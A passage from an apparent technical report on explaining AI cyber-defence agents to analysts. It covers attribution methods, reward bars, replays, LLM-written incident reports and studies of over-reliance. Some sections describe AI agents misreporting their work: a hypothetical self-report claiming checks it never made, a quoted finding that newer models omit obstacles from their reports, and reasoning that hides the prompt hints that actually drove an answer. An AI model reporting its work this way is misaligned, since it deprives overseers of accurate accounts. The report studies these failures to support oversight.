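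Even well-worded scores do not explain why A chose P over C, because the equivalent inputs for C were the same. Shi and Liu (2025), in *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the method to compare the best action with its alternatives, but they tested it only on small standard problems such as GridWorld and Taxi. On the ship, such a comparison might show that the alert on S raised the probability of containing P more than the probability of containing C. It would not show what in A's training produced the difference.

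### Splitting the expected reward

Reward decomposition explains an action by what the agent expects to gain and lose from it. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that learns a separate estimate for each type of reward. The total for action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where Q_c is the expected future reward of type c. The agent chooses the action with the highest total. After each action during training, it moves every Q_c a little towards the reward of that type it has just received plus its discounted estimate for the next step. People can then compare the parts as a set of bars.

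For step 5, the estimates might look like this, in arbitrary units:

| Action | Security | Service | Cost of acting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain P | +8 | −3 | −1 | 4 |
| Wait | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Containing P is better than waiting by 3, because it gains 7 in security but loses 3 in service and 1 for the action itself. An incident manager can follow this explanation without knowing the policy's inputs, and it comes closer to the higher-level explanation that participants in the BMT study wanted. Negative numbers are also easier to understand here, because losing service is plainly bad.

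The method may also help with C. If containing C scored +3 for security, −1 for service and −1 for the action, its total would be 1, and the analyst could see that A expected much less security from it. A developer could then check whether attackers in training usually targeted propulsion.

Cyber defence suits this method because its rewards are often already split into parts. CybORG deducts points for each machine under the attacker's control, for disruption of the main operational server and for every machine the defender restores. Frazer-Nash describes an ARCD project in which the company Roke trained defenders with two separate objectives, protecting the network and keeping its critical functions running.

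But the bars accurately explain the decision only if the agent chooses by adding them up, as the agent in Anderson and colleagues' study does. On BMT's ship, the policy chooses the action, and the critic only helps to train the policy. A developer could train a critic for each type of reward afterwards, but the resulting bars would show the rewards expected from containing P under that policy, which might not be why the policy chose the action. Those bars would still help an analyst weigh the action, provided they are labelled "expected effects" and not "reasons".

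### An experiment with reward bars and saliency maps

Anderson and colleagues tested their reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent choose targets for its tank in a simple war game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the target and then saw which one the agent chose.

One group also saw reward bars after each decision. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect an agent's output. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

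People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), but neither explanation alone improved scores significantly. When the researchers pooled the groups, people with reward bars did better than those without (p = 0.012). The advantage for saliency maps was weaker and not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086).

Part of the benefit from reward bars may come from how the descriptions were scored. The researchers had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and a description earned a quarter of the basic marks for saying that the agent tried to maximise its score. Of the 46 participants who said this, 36 had seen the bars.

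A flaw in the agent gives better evidence. During training it had sometimes fired on its own side at random, so it learned to predict heavy penalties for friendly damage even when it attacked an enemy. Only eight participants showed that they understood this, and all eight had seen reward bars. On the ship, the same kind of display might reveal that an agent isolates too many machines because it overestimates the damage from waiting.

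The bars also had drawbacks. People who saw them reported higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). The bars did not clearly help people predict the agent's next action, and at 3 of the 14 decisions the group with both bars and maps did worst while the group with neither did best. The full display had 24 reward bars, each with five saliency maps, for a game with four possible actions. The invented ship has 13 possible actions (three for each of four machines, plus waiting), so three types of reward would need 39 bars. An analyst should probably see only the chosen action and one or two alternatives.

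When explaining their predictions, people who saw only reward bars also mentioned the current state of the game less often than any other group. An analyst might likewise study the bars and neglect the network diagram. The researchers suspect the layout contributed, because the bars were some distance from the game map.

Two years later, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* supported the case for reward bars. In its two user studies, reward decomposition helped people identify what agents prioritised.

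The evidence for saliency maps is less encouraging. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pacman agent's moves equally well from saliency maps and plain screenshots. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used the maps and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing each hypothesis by changing the situation. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers have still used saliency maps mainly for exploration, and reports finding only two earlier studies that analysed the maps systematically and quantitatively.

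### Replaying the incident

Scenario replay reruns a recorded incident, either unchanged to help people follow what happened, or with one action altered to show what might have happened instead. Suppose a developer reruns step 5, and the attacker damages propulsion in 60 of 100 runs with A waiting but in only 5 with P contained. Those results would strongly support containment.

The replay results would not show why A contained P, though, because the developer, not A's policy, chose the altered action. Imagine a second agent that contains P whenever S raises an alert at an odd-numbered time step. This is a terrible reason, but S raised its alert at step 3, so the second agent would also contain P at step 5. If both agents behave alike from step 6 onwards, altering step 5 would produce the same results for both, apart from chance. Replay can therefore show that containing P was a good move,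 but not whether A had a good reason for it.

To investigate why the agent acted, the developer has to change what it observes and let the policy choose. If deleting the alert on S cuts the probability of containing P from 0.60 to 0.12, the alert mattered. If moving the alert from step 3 to step 4 has the same effect, something is badly wrong with the policy. This test follows the logic that Atrey and colleagues recommend for saliency maps. It needs only the policy and the recorded observations, so it requires less than a full replay. The BMT prototype may have let users make such changes, but Revell does not describe how its replay worked.

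Replays with an altered action need more care. Even a valid action in CybORG sometimes fails by chance, so a single run proves little. The attacker must also be able to react to the change, and its reaction depends on its strategy. CybORG has one scripted attacker that knows the network and goes straight for the operational server, and another that explores as it goes. Waiting at step 5 could be disastrous against the first but fairly harmless against the second.

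The starting point can also bias the result. A replay that begins from the true state at step 5 always has P infected, so it will tend to favour containment. A fairer test would start from many states that fit what A knew, including some where P is infected and some where it is clean. The event tables of Claypoole and colleagues would be convenient for comparing the runs.

### Which method for which view

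| Method | What it can show at step 5 | What it needs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Which inputs raised or lowered the probability of containing P | The policy, A's observation and typical values for missing inputs | Step-by-step view, in words if live and with full scores in replay |
| Reward decomposition | What containing P should gain and lose | A separate estimate for each type of reward | Step-by-step view, including live |
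| Replay with an altered action | What would probably have followed from waiting | A realistic simulator, a model of the attacker and many runs | Postmortem view |
| Input test | Whether a particular input changed the choice | The policy and A's recorded observations | Postmortem view, or a simple check in a live one |

For an analyst on watch, reward decomposition is probably the best of these, because the analyst must weigh security against service when deciding whether to leave P isolated. Shapley values and input tests are more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the policy is sound. An incident manager deciding how much authority A should keep needs both a replay, to see whether containment helped, and an input test, to see whether A had a sensible reason for it.

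Frazer-Nash reports that Intellium AI, another company in ARCD, tested whether displaying SHAP scores would help attackers reconstruct sensitive training data and found that it would not. The result may not apply to other explanation methods.

### Juvenal and the agent's neurons

Shapley values treat the policy as a black box. Cambridge Consultants, an engineering company in ARCD, spent four months studying the neurons inside a policy. The team started from policy dissection, a technique that matches an agent's neurons to features of its movement, so that stimulating a neuron produces a chosen movement. A network defender doesn't move, so the team matched neurons to the agent's observations instead. The team could then infer the state of the network as the agent perceived it from the neurons' activity.

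The team also developed Juvenal, a neural network that uses the activity in the agent's last hidden layer to help link the state of the network to the agent's action. Juvenal therefore examines an agent after training, and nothing in the ARCD summaries suggests that it affects how the agent learns.

At step 5, this approach might show whether the alert on S had reached the last layer by the time A chose its action. If that layer carried no trace of the alert, the alert could not have affected the choice. Finding a trace would not prove that the alert affected the choice, because a network can carry information that makes no difference to its output. Stimulating or suppressing the relevant neurons would be a better test.

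Revell also notes that later neurons drop information the agent does not treat as important, so they can't reveal everything it observed. Juvenal is itself a neural network, so someone would have to check that its account of the agent is right.

Frazer-Nash describes the results as initial proof and says that policy dissection does not transfer immediately to cyber security. The public summaries give no accuracy figures for Juvenal and mention no tests with analysts. The team recommended adding real-time feedback and descriptions in plain language.

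### DeepXplain and explanation during training

Another option is to make explanation part of how the agent learns. ARCD funded an 18-month attempt by the company Camulos to develop defenders that could give causal explanations operators would readily understand. Frazer-Nash reports that the field is still at a very early stage and needs significant advances before it is useful for cyber security.

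Phan and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepXplain*, have gone further, with an agent that defends a company network against long, multi-stage attacks. The agent turns system logs into a graph of programs, files and connections, estimates which stage the attack has reached, and chooses a response. At each time step, an explanation module identifies:

- the part of the graph that best supports the estimated stage;
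- the earlier time steps that most affected the estimate;
- the features to which the chosen action was most sensitive.

For step 5, this might highlight a program on S that had opened a connection to P, along with the alert at step 3. The module ignores the sign of each effect, which avoids the trouble with negative scores but means the analyst cannot tell whether a feature counted for or against the action. Some features are also internal numbers the network has learned, so they have no obvious names.

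During training, the agent maximises

J = J_RL − λ₁L + λ₂Conf,

where J_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. L measures the mismatch between the features that drive the policy and the evidence in the explanation, so the agent loses reward for acting on anything else. Conf is a score for the quality of the explanation. The two λ values set how much these terms count, and Phan and Bauschert used 0.1 and 0.05.

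The evaluation compared DeepXplain with the same defender trained without the extra terms, with explanations added afterwards. An attack episode counted as a success if the agent kept the attacker from reaching a critical stage, such as stealing data.

| Measure | Explanations added afterwards | DeepXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Average F1 score across attack stages | 0.887 | 0.915 |
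| Explanation confidence (Conf) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Fidelity | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Share of the graph in the explanation | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The higher success rate matters because people often assume that a more explainable agent must perform worse. The mismatch term seems to have helped most, since removing it lowered the F1 score from 0.915 to 0.900, while removing the confidence term lowered it only to 0.910.

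The gain in explanation confidence is less impressive, because the agent was rewarded for raising that score. Without the reward, confidence was 0.74, barely above the 0.71 for explanations added afterwards. Fidelity is a better test because the agent did not train on it directly. It measures how far the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the researchers remove the evidence that the explanation identifies.

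Training the policy and the explanation to agree can also make a mistake look well supported. If the agent misjudges the stage of the attack, both may rest on the same wrong evidence. The confidence score rises when the evidence is concentrated in a few time steps. This is an odd thing to reward in an agent that defends against slow attacks, whose signs may build up gradually.

Phan and Bauschert say their results demonstrate greater trustworthiness, but they measured whether the explanations match the model, not whether an analyst could use them to spot a bad containment action. They involved no analysts and leave work with human operators for later.

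## Explanations written by language models

An incident manager can't use DeepXplain's output until it is put into sentences, which a language model can do in seconds. A language model can also act as the defender and write its own explanations. Both approaches give the analyst a fluent paragraph about why P went offline, but the paragraph's value depends on which approach produced it.

### Three texts about step 5

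Suppose that A is still the trained policy, and that a separate language model receives the record of step 5 and writes a description:

> Agent A isolated propulsion controller P because file server S, which connects to P, had raised an alert. P itself had raised no alert.

A language model that explains a defensive action did not choose the action and has no access to the inner workings of the policy that did. If the model's record included Shapley values, the reason it gives is as reliable as those values. If the record held only alerts and actions, the model has inferred a plausible reason from the situation, much as participants in the BMT study did. The explanation could be worded identically in both cases, so the display should show what information the model was given.

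Now suppose that a language-model agent replaces the policy. Before acting, it writes a self-report:

> S raised an alert two steps ago and connects to both controllers. I have checked both. The attacker has most likely reached P, so I am isolating it.

This shows that the model produced these words before it issued the command, so they may have influenced the action. It does not show that they did, or that they are true. An explanation the agent writes only when somebody asks for one afterwards is even weaker evidence, because it can't have influenced an action the agent had already taken.

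The third text is a log of the tools the agent called and the data it read:

| Order | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read current alerts | W, S |
| 2 | Read connections of S | W, P, C |
| 3 | Read status of P | No alert |
| 4 | Contain P | Succeeded; P infected |

The software around the model writes this log. *Frontier AI*, a 2026 Bank of England article summarising discussions among firms, calls that software and its controls a "harness". The log shows which data reached the agent, which commands went out and in what order, as long as the agent can't edit it. The order matters at step 5, where the decision to contain P came before the discovery that it was infected.

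The log also shows that a statement in the self-report is false. The agent wrote that it had checked both controllers, but it never read the status of C. The log can't show which results affected the choice. For example, the agent read the connections of S but might have ignored them.

### Language-model defenders in ARCD

Several suppliers to the ARCD programme tried language models as defenders. One, ADSP, gave GPT-4 a description of the network in plain language and let it choose actions without training it for the task. Frazer-Nash reports that this agent won 90% of episodes in the ship control environment and all episodes in PrimAITE, a simulator built for ARCD. ADSP added a memory module, so the agent could refer to past strategies, and an explanation module, which "provided insights" into its decisions. When ADSP altered the environments slightly, the agent did well only if what it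 already knew was still relevant.

The public summary doesn't describe how the explanation module worked. If the module asked GPT-4 to explain its own choices, the explanations were self-reports. Nothing in the summary suggests that ADSP compared them with what caused the actions or showed them to analysts.

Tulpa, which also interviewed military stakeholders, built a team of language models with separate roles. Some handled logging, detection and prediction, one criticised proposals, one chose the action, and a "Green Advocate" looked after ordinary network users. The average score was −125.4, compared with −273 for a leading reinforcement learning algorithm (closer to zero is better). Teams of five or six models did best, as did teams that periodically lost a member, perhaps because the loss reduced bias.

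Yet Tulpa also found that the models' reasoning often led to unpredictable or inappropriate actions, and concluded that this limits their use as defenders where the risks are high. A good average score can hide such actions, since an agent may stop a healthy engine once and still win most of its episodes.

The suspected causes are a particular problem for explanation. According to Tulpa, the models were probably biased towards words that were repeated in the prompt or appeared in certain positions, and they sometimes invented actions. At step 5, W has been on the alert list for four steps and S for two. An agent might focus on W only because its name keeps appearing, but its self-report would probably give a sensible argument about W instead.

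In a second phase of its Juvenal project, Cambridge Consultants instead made explanation a target during training. One network chose the action and a separate one classified the behaviour. This allowed the system to give short explanations, for example that it changed the access rules for one node because of a suspected denial-of-service attack, based on very high traffic on a named link. Frazer-Nash reports no loss of performance. These explanations are less flexible than a language model's, but the part of the system that explains has direct access to the activity of the part that acts.

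These are all early results from simulators, and the summaries don't mention analysts judging the agents' responses or explanations. Language models have also advanced several generations since GPT-4. Commercial security products now use language-model agents, though mostly to decide which alerts are real. According to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, Google's triage agent is generally available and supports remediation and closing alerts, while analysts keep control of critical, high-impact actions. Firms in the Bank of England's discussions generally consider direct deployment on live networks riskier, so they are exploring isolated test environments.

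A newer model can report its own work less completely than an older one. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the two GPT-6.2 models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. On the ship, such an obstacle could be a containment command that failed twice before it worked. The log would include both failures even if the model's report left them out.

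### Why written reasoning may not match the decision

Written reasoning before an answer is known as a chain of thought. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) sets out the process in two stages. With x for the prompt, c for the chain of thought and a for the answer or action,

c ~ p(c | x), then a ~ p(a | x, c).

The model first generates the reasoning c from the prompt, then the action a from the prompt and c together. The prompt is still an input at the second stage, so something in it can affect the action without appearing in the reasoning. The action may also hardly depend on c if the prompt alone is enough to determine it.

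*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues in which the prompt contained a hint to the answer. Models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. The paper also describes work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model continues writing long after it has reached its answer.

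In a security centre, the hint could be a remark in the incident ticket, such as "bridge suspects P". If the agent then contains P and its chain of thought discusses the link from S, the analyst could conclude that the agent reached the same suspicion independently. But the agent may only have repeated the bridge's opinion, in which case the analyst is counting one piece of evidence twice. An attacker who can get text into the logs could plant a hint in the same way.

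Developers can test for this with the method in *Position*. They change the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning, then check whether the agent's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. This resembles the input test for a trained policy, except that developers use the agent's stated reasoning to choose which input to change. Suppose that the language-model agent contains P in 18 of 20 runs on the original record, and in 17 of 20 after a developer removes the connection between S and P. The connection made little difference, however prominent it was in the reasoning. But the agent may have had another sufficient reason, so the developer would need to vary other inputs, including the remark from the bridge, before calling the reasoning unfaithful.

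The review also cites Emmons and colleagues and Sydney Von Arx, who observed in 2025 that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can decide to isolate a workstation with an obvious alert without writing out its reasoning, so the text beside that action may have played no part in the decision. Tracing an attacker through a dozen machines over twenty steps is harder, so the model is more likely to have used the intermediate conclusions it wrote down. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that base models that predict text better also reason better without written steps, so these models may need written reasoning for fewer tasks.

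### Text that an analyst can check

Even so, an explanation that doesn't record the model's reasoning can help an analyst at step 5 decide whether to leave P isolated. The decision depends on whether S raised an alert, whether S connects to P and whether P is infected. The analyst can check each of these if the explanation links to the alert, the network map and the containment result. If all three are true, there is a good case for keeping P offline, whatever led the agent to act.

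This reply works for judging the action but not the agent. No matter how well the case for step 5 is documented, an incident manager deciding whether to let A stop propulsion again still needs tests of what A responds to.

Links to evidence also don't prevent selective accounts. A paragraph could cite the alert, the connection and the infection correctly but still give the analyst a one-sided case by leaving out that P had been silent and that the ship was under way. The writer should therefore have to include the main evidence against the action, and somebody should check for omissions as well as errors. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) cites a study in which Kramer and colleagues found that fully automatic incident summaries often omitted key details and introduced factual errors, and that summaries were more reliable when people took part.

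### DeepFaith

DeepFaith is an attempt to build checking into the writing of incident reports. It extends DeepXplain, and its designers argue that language models should communicate verified evidence and not act as reasoning engines on their own. It therefore produces descriptions of another agent's decision. Each report contains a summary of the attack, a timeline and a reason for the defensive action, and the system creates it in four stages:

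1. It converts the defender's outputs into plain text fields. These cover the estimated stage of the attack, the key time steps, the relevant part of the graph, and the action with its explanation.
2. It puts the fields into a prompt that tells the language model to make no unsupported claims. The prompt includes the probability of the most likely attack stage, so that the model can word uncertain findings cautiously.
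3. The model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, writes a report of at most 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).
4. A checker breaks the report into single claims and compares them with the evidence. If too few match, the model writes the report again.

The measure of faithfulness is the share of claims that match:

F = supported claims ÷ all claims.

A report passes if F is at least 0.8. In the paper's worked example, an attacker steals credentials on a workstation and uses them to reach a database server. The defender estimates a 0.78 probability that the attacker is moving between machines and chooses to isolate the network interface. The report's F is 0.83, so it passes.

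A report with six claims, five of them supported, would get that score. Because every claim has the same weight, the score would be the same whether the unsupported claim about the ship was a trivial detail or the statement that C is clean. Marking the unsupported claim on the display, which is possible because the checker has already identified it, would help an analyst more than passing the report as a whole.

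Phan and colleagues ran simulated attacks on a test network with four zones and compared DeepFaith with three alternatives. The first filled in a fixed template. The second gave DeepXplain's output, with no special structure, to the same language model that DeepFaith uses. The third did the same but had the model write out its reasoning first.

| Measure | Template | Plain model | Reasoning first | DeepFaith |
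|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (F) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Share of timeline events at a key time step | – | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Rate of invented events | 5.2% | 21.4% | 15.8% | 6.1% |
| Length in tokens | 120 | 180 | 200 | 130 |

The paper also reports that unsupported claims fell from 0.32 to 0.08, but this measure is 1 − F, so it adds no new information. Giving the model structured evidence helped much more than asking it to reason first. The checker contributes to the score directly because it rejects reports that do badly on the measure used to judge them, but it isn't the main cause of the gain, since F was still 0.86 when the researchers removed it.

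The gain is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the plain model apparently did not receive the defender's stage probabilities, so it had to infer the stage of the attack, and any wrong guess counted against it. Second, 28% of the template's claims counted as unsupported, even though a template that copies fields from the evidence should make almost no unsupported claims, and its rate of invented events was the lowest of the four. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy or describe how the checker extracts and matches claims.

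The template's main weakness was omitting critical evidence, which it did at a rate of 22.5%. A template might still be the better choice for a short notice during an incident, when a wrong statement could do more harm than a missing one. DeepFaith gave the wrong reason for the defensive action at a rate of 7.5%. This was the lowest rate of the four, but such errors matter a good deal in a report meant to explain the action.

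"Faithful" here means faithful to the defence system's outputs. If the defender misjudges the stage of an attack, a report that repeats the mistake is still scored as fully faithful. The report's account of why the agent acted summarises DeepXplain's explanation, which only approximates the policy. DeepFaith checks whether the report matches that explanation but would not catch errors in it.

How assertively the model writes depends on the probability assigned to the attack stage, not on the probability that the action was right. On the ship, a confident sentence about the attacker's progress could make it sound equally certain that containing P was right.

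No analysts judged the reports. Phan and colleagues say that the reports reduce mental load and help analysts calibrate their trust, but they measured neither effect. The paper is also unclear about when an analyst would read a report. In its worked example, the policy selects isolation and an analyst isolates the machine after the report, so the report may be a request for approval or an account of something already done.

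With models of 3 to 7 billion parameters in place of Llama 2, F was between 0.84 and 0.90. A ship or other isolated site could run a model of that size locally, so it would not have to send details of an attack over a satellite link.

### How a deployed product shows an agent's steps

Microsoft sells a language-model agent that triages alerts in its Defender security platform. The agent decides whether an alert is a real attack, closes false alarms itself and leaves real attacks open for an analyst. Its explanations therefore cover its judgments about alerts rather than remedial actions. According to Microsoft's documentation, the platform displays these explanations in several layers.

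A card on the incident page shows the verdict and the main incriminating evidence. From there the analyst can select "View agent activity" to see the steps that led to the verdict, and a separate page shows the full workflow as a diagram. According to Microsoft's blog post about the phishing version, each phase appears as a card that expands to show the signals, evidence and logic. Microsoft also keeps audit logs of the agent's decisions, reasoning and actions.

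This layering suits both live and later use, since the analyst on watch can read the verdict and a reviewer can later follow the steps behind it. But it is unclear from the documentation whether the software builds the workflow from recorded tool calls or from text the model wrote. If it uses both, a step such as "checked the sender's history" could be a logged query or only text the model generated. A label on each card could show which source the step came from.

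According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the agent uses its intermediate steps to build context and refine its analysis, and analysts see the same steps in an "Investigation timeline". Analysts are therefore at least seeing working steps rather than an account written for them afterwards.

Both companies present text alongside a diagram or timeline. Results from outside security, including those of Wu and colleagues, favour graphics over text. Security analysts may respond differently, but a security centre trying out such a product could show the diagram or timeline first and let analysts open the text if they want it.

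Microsoft's documentation advises that the people who monitor the agent have at least the same permissions as the agent. An analyst without access to a mailbox that the agent searched can read the explanation but can't open the evidence behind it.

Analysts can also change a verdict and record why. For email alerts, the agent can turn the correction into a lesson for similar cases, which the analyst can preview before saving. The preview is a useful explanation because it shows how the agent interpreted the correction.

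Microsoft says that the phishing version of the agent improved accuracy and efficiency in controlled evaluations, but the documentation gives no figures, and the newer support for cloud and identity alerts is still mostly in preview. The product's performance page shows daily activity, average time to triage and computing capacity used, but not how often the agent is wrong. The agent's most harmful mistakes are likely to be real attacks that it closed as false alarms. Those alerts have explanations too, but analysts have little reason to open them unless the security centre regularly reviews a sample.

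## Telling a good explanation from a good agent

An analyst who knows that P was infected may rate the explanation for step 5 highly only because A was right. But a faithful explanation might reveal that A contains P whenever S raises an alert at an odd-numbered time step. The analyst may mark that explanation down because the reason is absurd, even though exposing such a serious fault is about the most useful thing it could do. This is why Revell warns that an evaluation must separate the agent's performance from the quality of the explanation.

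Another ARCD project had the same problem. Decision Lab, working with Actica Consulting, built a model to spot malicious insiders, combining a neural network with logical rules that users could query one at a time. Revell describes the display as clear and user-friendly. But the model was poor at classifying malicious behaviour, which made it hard to show how useful the explanations were. That project dealt with detection, but a weak defender would also make it hard to show the value of a good explanation.

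### Trust, satisfaction, understanding and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help its user when the outcome is uncertain. Satisfaction is how a person feels about an explanation. Understanding is how closely the person's mental model matches the agent, and reliance is what the person does, such as leaving a host isolated because the agent isolated it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes reliance as appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

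Any of these can change while the others stay the same. An analyst may trust A more after a quiet month without learning anything about its policy. Replacing a bar chart with a sentence may raise satisfaction even if both contain the same facts. An analyst who learns that A ignores whether the ship is under way understands it better, but still can't tell whether P is infected tonight. A standing rule to check a controller's own log before accepting a containment could improve reliance without changing anyone's opinion of the agent.

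Trust and reliance can also differ. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may have to rely on a system they don't much trust, as a contractor alone on a night shift might. They also warn that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without properly assessing its advice.

### An example with 40 decisions

As a made-up example, suppose an agent makes 40 decisions, 30 right and 10 wrong. An analyst judges all 40 without explanations, then judges them again with explanations in an otherwise identical trial.

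| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 24 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total accepted | 29 | 38 |
| Correct judgements | 29 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

A correct judgement means accepting a right decision or rejecting a wrong one, so the totals are 24 + 5 = 29 without explanations and 29 + 1 = 30 with them. A project team could truthfully report that explanations raised both acceptance and accuracy, even though accuracy rose by only one decision and accepted errors rose from five to nine. An analyst who accepted all 40 decisions without reading anything would also have scored 30.

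A better measure of whether the analyst can tell good decisions from bad is

D = share of right decisions accepted − share of wrong decisions accepted.

Without explanations, D is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. With them, it is 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07. The analyst has almost stopped discriminating.

Whether this does any harm depends on how much each kind of mistake loses. The explanations led the analyst to accept five more right decisions and four more wrong ones. On the earlier figures, leaving an infected controller connected loses 1 and isolating a healthy one loses 0.2. If all 40 decisions were containments, accepting the five extra right ones would avoid a loss of 5 × 1 = 5, and accepting the four extra wrong ones would lose 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. If all 40 were decisions to leave a controller connected, the analyst would avoid a loss of 5 × 0.2 = 1 but lose 4 × 1 = 4. The explanations could therefore help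 when A contains a controller but do harm when A does nothing, as it did with C.

### Experiments on accepting wrong advice

The best-known evidence comes from Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They noticed that earlier studies had credited explanations with improving decisions when the AI was much more accurate than its users. In those studies, anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online and had about 100 in each group after screening. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

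Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% without the explanation and 88% with it, which was not a significant difference. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, which the overall figures don't show.

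Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. People can doubt a recommendation without knowing the right answer. An analyst who rejects a recommendation to contain P, for example, still has to work out what to do about the attacker.

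Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were fairly priced. The AI advising them was right 75% of the time, the same proportion as in the invented example. Everyone saw its overall verdict. Some also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

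| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People with the fuller display made more correct decisions because they followed a mostly reliable AI more often. They were no better at spotting its errors, and even they did worse than the AI would have done alone.

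When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made practically no difference. Yet the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when the verdicts agreed than when they differed. Both verdicts came from the same language model, so they could share mistakes.

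This is a problem for a display like C-MADF's, because an analyst could easily treat its two policies as independent sources of evidence. Agreement between them might be better evidence than it was for the cars, but a designer would need to measure that before showing agreement on the display.

Written explanations did less harm than the separate verdicts. With explanations, people followed right advice more often (74.6%, up from 69.9%) and overrode wrong advice slightly less often (37.7%, down from 40.0%), though the drop in overrides could easily be chance. But Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the effect of explanations depended on whether the AI was right, so the result is weak evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

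Other studies offer better counter-evidence. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explanations improved people's accuracy on the book reviews by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and they learned the correct answer after every review, so they may have grown wary of the AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. It also describes a study in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, whereas clickable sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. This is another reason to link the explanation for step 5 to its evidence.

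Some people reject good advice whatever explanation comes with it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues in which under-reliance persisted despite explanations. Another approach is to make people weigh the evidence themselves, for example by asking for their own answer first, as in the alien-medicine experiment. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes this approach from helping people understand the system.

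Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. They found that explanations or other interventions improved it in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices. Security analysts can check an agent's claims in ways novices can't, so explanations may serve them better, but a team building a defender shouldn't assume so without testing.

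### Why an unfaithful explanation can please

An analyst could be given either of two explanations for why the agent that reacts to odd-numbered time steps contained P. One is that S was probably infected and had a connection to P. The other is that S raised its alert at step 3, an odd number. The first is false as an account of the agent's decision, but it matches what an analyst would have thought, so analysts will probably rate it higher for satisfaction and trust. Participants in the BMT study likewise responded better to features that matched their own mental model.

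Agreement with the action has a similar effect. An analyst who would have contained P anyway has little reason to examine the explanation, and may credit it for a conclusion they reached on their own. Average ratings will then depend heavily on how often the agent does what analysts expect.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases for some groups, picking whatever would be most convincing. These phrases did not come from the model, so they could match the actual basis for its predictions only by coincidence. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw them rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Accuracy was not significantly better than with the model's own explanations.

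A faithful explanation can also mislead people who interpret it using the wrong mental model. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from a picture of the game and an explanation. Guessing would have been correct 25% of the time.

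| Explanation | Goals identified correctly | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

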